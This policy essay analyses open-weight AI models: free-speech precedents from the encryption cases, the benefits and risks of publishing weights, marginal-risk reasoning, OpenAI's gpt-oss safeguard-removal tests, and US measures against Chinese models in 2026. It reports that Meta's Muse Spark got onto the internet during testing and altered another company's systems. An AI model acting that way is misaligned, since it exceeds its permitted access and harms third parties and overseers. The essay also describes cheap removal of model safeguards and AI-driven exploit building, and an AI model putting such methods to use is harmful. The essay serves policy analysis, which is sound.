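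Officials could refuse a licence to export encryption whenever the export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no narrower standard. Officials were supposed to decide within 90 days, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The decision was narrow. The judges did not say that all software is speech, and they gave no opinion on object code, the binary digits that a computer runs after another program has translated the source code. Snuffle was under four printed pages long and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in its ideas, so exporting it was more like conduct than speech.

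The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. In a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), he reported that a government lawyer had told the court the government would not enforce several parts of them. The court then dismissed the case because the dispute was no longer concrete enough to decide.

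Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but that he might need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the same code. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to his class. A US export order against two Anthropic models raised the issue of foreign nationals again in June 2026.

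In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but it gave more weight to what code does than the *Bernstein* judges had. It said that courts should consider this function when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. The government must still show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules. Their opinion is still precedent in the Sixth Circuit, unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, which was withdrawn and is not binding.

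### Are model weights speech?

These cases give AI developers an argument against any law that requires permission to publish weights, including some of the 2026 proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models. But the cases concerned text that people could read, and nobody learns how a model works by reading its billions of weights.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on that difference. He argues that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, while weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. That would make weights more like object code, whose First Amendment status the *Bernstein* judges left undecided. Snuffle fits in a short pamphlet, while GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, printed 500 to a page, would fill three million pages.

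A model's output may not help its developer's case much either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can give an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject. It is hard to call that a message from one human to another. The article treats AI systems as tools that people may use for expression. Such tools would get some protection, but less than speech itself.

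On the other side, another article in Lawfare argues that large language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity and little else. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. The article admits that this is contestable, and the claim seems too strong. A model can also operate a computer or search for security flaws, and a developer who publishes one usually gives people those abilities too.

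A more modest argument is that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, repeat experiments and build on the results. These researchers see the weights as part of a scientific exchange, even if nobody reads the numbers directly. *Junger* supports at least considering that use, since the court refused to deny code First Amendment protection merely because it is also functional.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, and that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint. But they also think courts would treat limits on open release, or even on hosted access, as a prior restraint by an agency, so a licensing law would still face constitutional problems even if weights were not considered speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*,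 also thinks that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left little room for federal regulation of open-weight models.

### Safeguards for a licensing law

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because a government that waits for the courts to decide may lose its whole licensing system several years after creating it. The encryption cases indicate what those protections would have to be.

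The law would need definite criteria. The court in *Bernstein* found "national security" too vague, and "unsafe for public release" would have the same fault. Congress could specify which dangerous capabilities justify refusal and how an agency must test for them. The law would also need to set a short, fixed deadline for the agency that covered internal appeals and any referral to the President.

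A developer who was refused a licence would need quick access to a court. The Supreme Court set out these requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, and added that the censor must go to court itself and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether that last requirement applies to every kind of licence. But it would suit AI fairly well, because the agency would have the test results and know why it considered the model dangerous.

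Under *Junger*, the government would also have to show that refusing to allow a model's release directly reduces harm. This would be difficult if people can already download an equally capable model, because the marginal risk of another one is small. The government would have a better case against the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

Deadlines are the hardest of these safeguards to reconcile with safety. Evaluators may need months to understand a new model, and releasing its weights is irreversible. An agency that needs more time could ask a judge to extend the restraint, but the judge would have the same trouble as Warren in the *Progressive* case, since nobody can estimate the harm well. The government could also invoke the exception for publications that would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, an argument it did not make about encryption.

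### Ciphers and AI models

People who oppose controls on AI often cite the 1990s as proof that restricting software is futile and harmful. Part of that lesson applies to AI. A published model crosses borders as easily as PGP did, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Legal thresholds based on key length and training compute also share a weakness, because each uses a single number as a proxy for danger, and that number goes out of date as technology improves.

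US export law now reflects some of that lesson. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires agencies to consider whether a technology is being developed abroad, whether controls would limit its spread, and how they would affect American developers. The old munitions law did not require this. Cremean expects many controls on AI software to fail that test.

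The comparison with AI is much weaker on the harm that a release could do. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Officials feared that terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages. That was a real harm, but the program did not help anyone plan or carry out an attack. Wide use of encryption also made banking, medical records and private conversation safer. A capable AI model helps intruders as well as defenders, so the benefit depends on who acts first. The success of free encryption is therefore poor evidence that publishing every AI model would make people safer.

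Strong encryption also cost far less to produce than a frontier model does. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student and Zimmermann wrote PGP without a company behind him, so the government could never have identified every possible source of strong encryption. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and a government can find those in its own territory.

The encryption controls were most effective when a few American companies dominated the world market and could not risk breaking the rules. They lost much of their effect once foreign companies offered the same protection. Controls on frontier models could also work while few developers can build comparable ones. The high cost of training will slow the arrival of competitors, but only until one of them publishes its weights.

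## Publishing model weights: benefits and risks

Supporters and opponents of publishing model weights mostly agree about what publication lets people do, but disagree about how much good or harm follows and how much of it would have happened anyway.

### What people gain from open weights

Outsiders can audit an open-weight model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Having more people examine a model also makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Some safety research needs the weights themselves, particularly interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the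 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its research depends on such access. But weights alone do not let researchers repeat a model's training. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included a full recipe for the training data.

People who run a model on their own computers do not have to send anyone their data, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model they rely on. A small model can also work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

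Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, chose these examples to support its case. They are convincing but concern small, specialised models, so they support publishing such models much more than publishing frontier ones. There is little evidence on the total benefit. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to borrow estimates from related fields, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate is weak evidence about AI because ordinary software costs far less to run than a large model.

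The evidence on price is better. By September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla. The lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level was about a sixtieth of what it had been 45 months earlier. Competition from open-weight models probably contributed to that fall, but so did better chips and software. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Developers were less likely to get open models into working products, and the obstacle they named most often was the cost of computing.

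The remaining benefit is independence from a few companies and countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips AI needs. A country that cannot train a frontier model can still download one and adapt it, and nobody can later cut off its access.

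Users of open-weight models will still depend on someone else for the next version. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. Their users have reduced their dependence on American companies partly by relying more on Chinese ones.

Open weights may also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help protect itself during a breach linked to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems like the one that stopped this attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

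### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and it loses control over how the model behaves. Researchers have repeatedly removed the safeguards from open-weight models at little cost. Toh and Jain report that one team did this to a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta for less than $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, other people published hundreds of versions without safeguards. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

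Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models that customers can fine-tune, but a host can notice this and close the account. Toh and Jain argue that once weights are published, a safety test of the original model reveals little about the versions people will use, and nobody has to test those versions before sharing them.

Some of the damage from publishing weights is accidental. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A flaw in a popular model also spreads to every product other companies build on it. The developer cannot ensure that the model's output carries a watermark or other label identifying it as AI-generated.

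The developer cannot see what people do with the model either. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that Hugging Face used. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai, the model's developer, cannot detect or block such use of downloaded copies.

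This lack of visibility also makes the record of harm hard to interpret. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. A large attack would be obvious, but investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it looked for misuse of GPT-2.

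### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1.0% a year, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. Five developers publish models one after another, and each model adds 0.2 points. The regulator allows all five releases, and the chance of an attack doubles to 2.0% a year.

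| Release (invented figures) | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Model B | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Model C | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Model D | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Model E | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

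All five models pass, and the risk doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%. If the regulator had compared each release with the original 1.0%, it would have blocked Model B, which brings the total increase to 0.4 points.

Other baselines can make the same release look almost harmless. If the developer of Model E knows that a rival will publish an equivalent model a month later, releasing Model E makes a difference only for that month, which adds about 0.02 points to the risk for the year. But the rival can reason the same way about Model E, and then both publish, each believing that it has changed almost nothing.

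The risk added by publishing Model E also depends on how well the safeguards work on a hosted model with the same abilities. If attackers can always get around those safeguards, the risk is already 2.0% and publication adds nothing. If the safeguards stop every attacker, publication adds the full 0.2 points.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The latest models are a sensible baseline for a developer that wants to know what its own decision will change. A government that makes rules for every developer also needs a fixed baseline, because it is responsible for the total risk.

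The benefits of publishing a model, like the risks, should be measured against what is already available. If a new model is nearly the same as one already published, releasing it adds little risk but also little benefit. It is inconsistent to count only the risk a release adds while crediting it with all the benefits of open-weight models, such as those for farmers, researchers and neglected languages.

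### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk when it decided to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI simulated an attack on its own model by removing the model's refusals almost completely and training it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of what a version without safeguards would do.

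OpenAI tested whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in the company's own safety rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach this level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI wanted to know how much the release would add to what people could already get. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well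 as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model. OpenAI judged the marginal risk over existing open-weight models to be minimal.

OpenAI gave the Chinese models no extra training, so the comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Correcting this error would strengthen the comparison's conclusion.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI chose the baseline, judged the results and made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Each new release became part of the baseline for the next one, as in the invented example.

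OpenAI had also tried to make the model less knowledgeable by roughly halving several sources of biology data in its training. This made no clear difference, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that was trained without that cut. Bengio and colleagues describe more encouraging research, in which removing harmful material before training resisted later tampering ten times better than safeguards added afterwards. The two results may not conflict, since halving general biology data is much less targeted than removing the dangerous parts. Filtering is worth pursuing because a downloader cannot simply switch it off, but it may also remove useful abilities.

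### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's biology tests measured written answers. Making a virus also requires laboratory work, and good written advice may not be enough for someone who has never done any. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

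All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and in this respect resembled open-weight models without safeguards. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

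Very few people in either group completed the three central tasks: 4 of 77 (5.2%) with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but its results make a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

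The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with access to AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

These findings do not establish how much help a newer model would give. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best of mid-2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released that January, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, against 147 for o3. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and users may have become better at working with them. Only another trial in a real laboratory could show how much these changes matter.

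The trial also did not study trained biologists or organised groups. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker before they test a model, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time. OpenAI's tests assumed a well-funded expert in AI, while Hong and colleagues studied students working alone, so a reassuring result for one kind of attacker does not show that the other poses little risk.

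### How far open-weight models trail

The evidence on today's hosted models matters for open weights because open-weight models reach the same level some months later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model on that date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

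The gap between published and closed models grows between releases, because a published model stays the same while closed models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other methods give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models may therefore look stronger on public tests than they are in practice. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October.

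The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed on hacking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly, to four months, between October 2025 and May 2026. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves, so the gap to the most capable models is longer.

AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which limits who can misuse them at first, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

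### What has changed since the NTIA report

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, and it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew, as Toh and Jain summarise. That was a reasonable position at the time. Closed models were much weaker than today's, and a 2024 estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind them, depending on the task.

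Closed models have since become far better at hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI does not assume that open-weight models will make similar jumps, but it advises defenders to prepare in case they do. Chinese companies have also become the leading publishers of capable weights, so an American rule on publication would no longer cover most of the important developers.

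The government has been slower to build the monitoring that the NTIA recommended. Its voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open weights but finds the exemption hard to defend. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same scrutiny. He is right, because the government cannot tell when the NTIA's conclusion has stopped being true if it does not test open-weight models.

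### Proposals for tiered release

Several authors would replace the choice between open and closed with tiers, so that stricter conditions apply to more dangerous models.

| | Özcan and colleagues (2025) | Toh and Jain (2026) | Tse and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | A risk assessment and demonstrated safety | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Capability, likely attackers, conditions of use and society's defences |
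| Who applies it | Developers under common standards, later perhaps regulators | Independent evaluation bodies | Developers |
| Weights of frontier models | Open only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable | Never open to public download | May be open, but with a wider margin of safety than for closed models |

The 2025 proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. That is appropriate for an irreversible decision, but current tests may not be able to provide the proof. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A strict reading of the proposal would therefore stop every release of a powerful model, while a loose reading would leave developers to decide how much evidence is enough, much as they do now.

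Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and limited abilities. Models for research and business would require registration and other checks that increase with capability. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations through controlled access. A model's highest rating on any criterion would decide its tier, so a developer could not put a powerful model in the lowest tier by calling it educational.

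This plan would keep most of the benefits that Mozilla describes, but its restrictions would become less effective over time. If the top tier means the best models of the day, a dangerous model will drop out of it once better ones appear, even though it is still just as dangerous. If the top tier means a fixed level of danger, it will eventually include models that run on an ordinary computer, where vetting and logging cannot work. The fixed level is the safer choice, but it can only delay access to dangerous abilities.

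Tse and colleagues accept that developers will keep publishing frontier weights. They propose that developers set lower warning levels for these models than for closed ones, because nobody can add safeguards after release. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a leading developer whose business includes publishing open-weight models. It is useful that such a developer has accepted stricter limits in principle, but the framework still leaves Z.ai to judge its own models. It also does not cover the loss of human control over AI, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase this risk.

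### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes objects that restricting open-weight models may only move the risk to places where nobody monitors it. If people cannot get capable models legally, some will use them through informal channels and others will turn to providers not bound by Western rules. Poorer countries will become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

His evidence comes from related restrictions. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions on things that others will supply, but nobody can smuggle weights that their developer has kept secure. The argument is therefore strong when another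 country offers a comparable model, but weak when one developer is ahead of everyone else.

MacCarthy also thinks people exaggerate how easy evasion would be. Most users get weights from a few sites such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from large cloud companies, and a government can give orders to both. A ban on a model that had failed its safety tests would at least keep it out of ordinary products. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and servers would remain out of reach without international cooperation, especially with China.

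Gomes would prefer to leave the weights open and control the hardware. New chips could keep a verifiable record of what they run and limit large unapproved jobs, and an international body somewhat like the IAEA could oversee the system. This would preserve many of the benefits of open weights, including for countries that cannot train their own models. But the new chips would have to be adopted around the world, and existing chips would keep working for years. The system could also let governments watch what people do on their own computers, a danger to civil liberties that Gomes acknowledges. Small models would be the hardest to control, since they run on hardware that millions of people already own.

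## Chinese open-weight models and the 2026 proposals to restrict them

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot launched a very capable model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. US officials had no power to forbid publication, so they talked about punishing the company, discouraging Americans from using its models and limiting its access to chips. Each measure affects a different stage in the life of a model, but none affects publication directly.

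### The models in dispute

DeepSeek released V4 in the spring of 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, so few people could run it on their own computers. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, and other companies can now run K3 on their own servers.

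American companies want these models largely because they are cheap. When AISI had several models attack a simulated company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 while Moonshot was still its only host. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights.

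In one test, models tried to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They earned credit for each stage they completed. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the last stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target's computer. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

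The other test used the simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

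The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks if someone gives it a way in and tells it to proceed. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The evaluators ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on the V8 flaws alone.

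The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Those safeguards stay on for ordinary customers, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful than its scores suggest to a criminal who cannot get around a host's safeguards. Still, the tests gave no sign that Moonshot was about to publish a model with the abilities of the best closed ones. K3 added something to what people could already download, which was more a reason to prepare defences than to impose an emergency ban.

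A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. K3 was the first Chinese model on which AISI published a separate assessment.

### The complaint about distillation

Officials objected more strongly to copying than to hacking. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Malay Mail (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of extracting abilities from Claude, and that OpenAI had told lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too.

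Distillation is also a routine way to make a small, cheap model from a large one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how the administration tried to separate this use from theft. The administration accepts distillation that is small in scale or permitted by the original model's developer. It treats distillation as theft when a company does it on an industrial scale by using fake accounts, evading access limits or breaching the host's terms.

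That distinction is workable, but officials have to prove which side of it a company is on. A model may perform like Fable because of copying, published methods or its developer's own research. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether the recent Chinese models had learned from GPT systems. China's Ministry of Commerce denied the charge outright and said that companies in both countries use distillation widely, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

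In a statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so a country short of chips can use it to stay within a few months of the leaders. He does not think it lets China overtake the United States, because a copy depends on an original. This concern is about competition and national power and has little to do with the danger of any particular model. K3, for example, would be just as useful to an intruder if Moonshot had trained it entirely on its own data.

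Developers can defend against distillation themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Users can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, and a detection system looks for customers who extract answers in bulk. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported that outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text. It also lost revenue and may have disrupted some honest customers. The company urged other American hosts to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise move to whichever service is easiest to copy.

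### What Washington considered and what it adopted

Parts of the government wanted to act against Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts, the mildest of which was a security advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the models without forbidding it. All of them failed because other officials feared that regulation would stifle innovation. Some of those officials have since left.

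| Measure | How it would work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send US technology to a listed developer | No listing of the main model developers by mid-October |
| Financial sanctions | The government penalises developers for stealing from American companies | Threatened in July |
| Liability for hosting | American hosts must guarantee a Chinese model's security and pay for any breach | Dropped |
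| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department restricts the models as a threat to domestic supply chains | Dropped |
| Procurement bans | Agencies may not buy or use the models or products built on them | Bills in Congress |
| Limits on rented chips | Exporters need a licence if a data centre will serve large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November |

The Entity List was the measure that came closest to being used against a model developer. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The accusations against DeepSeek went beyond its published weights. A State Department official had told Reuters that the company supported China's military and intelligence services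 and had tried to get American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

After K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings, while insisting that the administration supported open-source models. Just Security published a proposal to phase in such penalties, so that companies would have a reason to change their behaviour before the next penalty. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

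Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with some exceptions for security work. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense and names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Alibaba. Opposition continued into early December, when a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

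The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on 20 November that compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison helps explain the appeal of a low price, but it is weaker on dependence, because a downloaded model works without its developer and is usually easier to replace than a phone network. Hidden faults would still be a problem, and the committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

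### Chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that subsidiaries of Chinese firms need a licence to buy these chips anywhere in the world (Quartz, 2026). The reminder did not settle whether Chinese companies could use chips owned by others over the internet. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to close this gap.

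Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

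The rule treats linked data centres as a single data centre. A data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips can also need a licence, and those that already had such customers must get one within 90 days. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for most sales to American-owned buyers.

This could seriously slow the training of the largest models, which needs many thousands of chips working together, but it would do less to limit smaller jobs. A Chinese company that rented a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres would struggle to train one huge model across them, but it could run experiments or serve customers. A seller must also know who the final user is, and a shell company can hide that.

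Enforcement can move slowly. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had routed restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, when they also added six other firms, one of them linked to Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that even then officials cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred.

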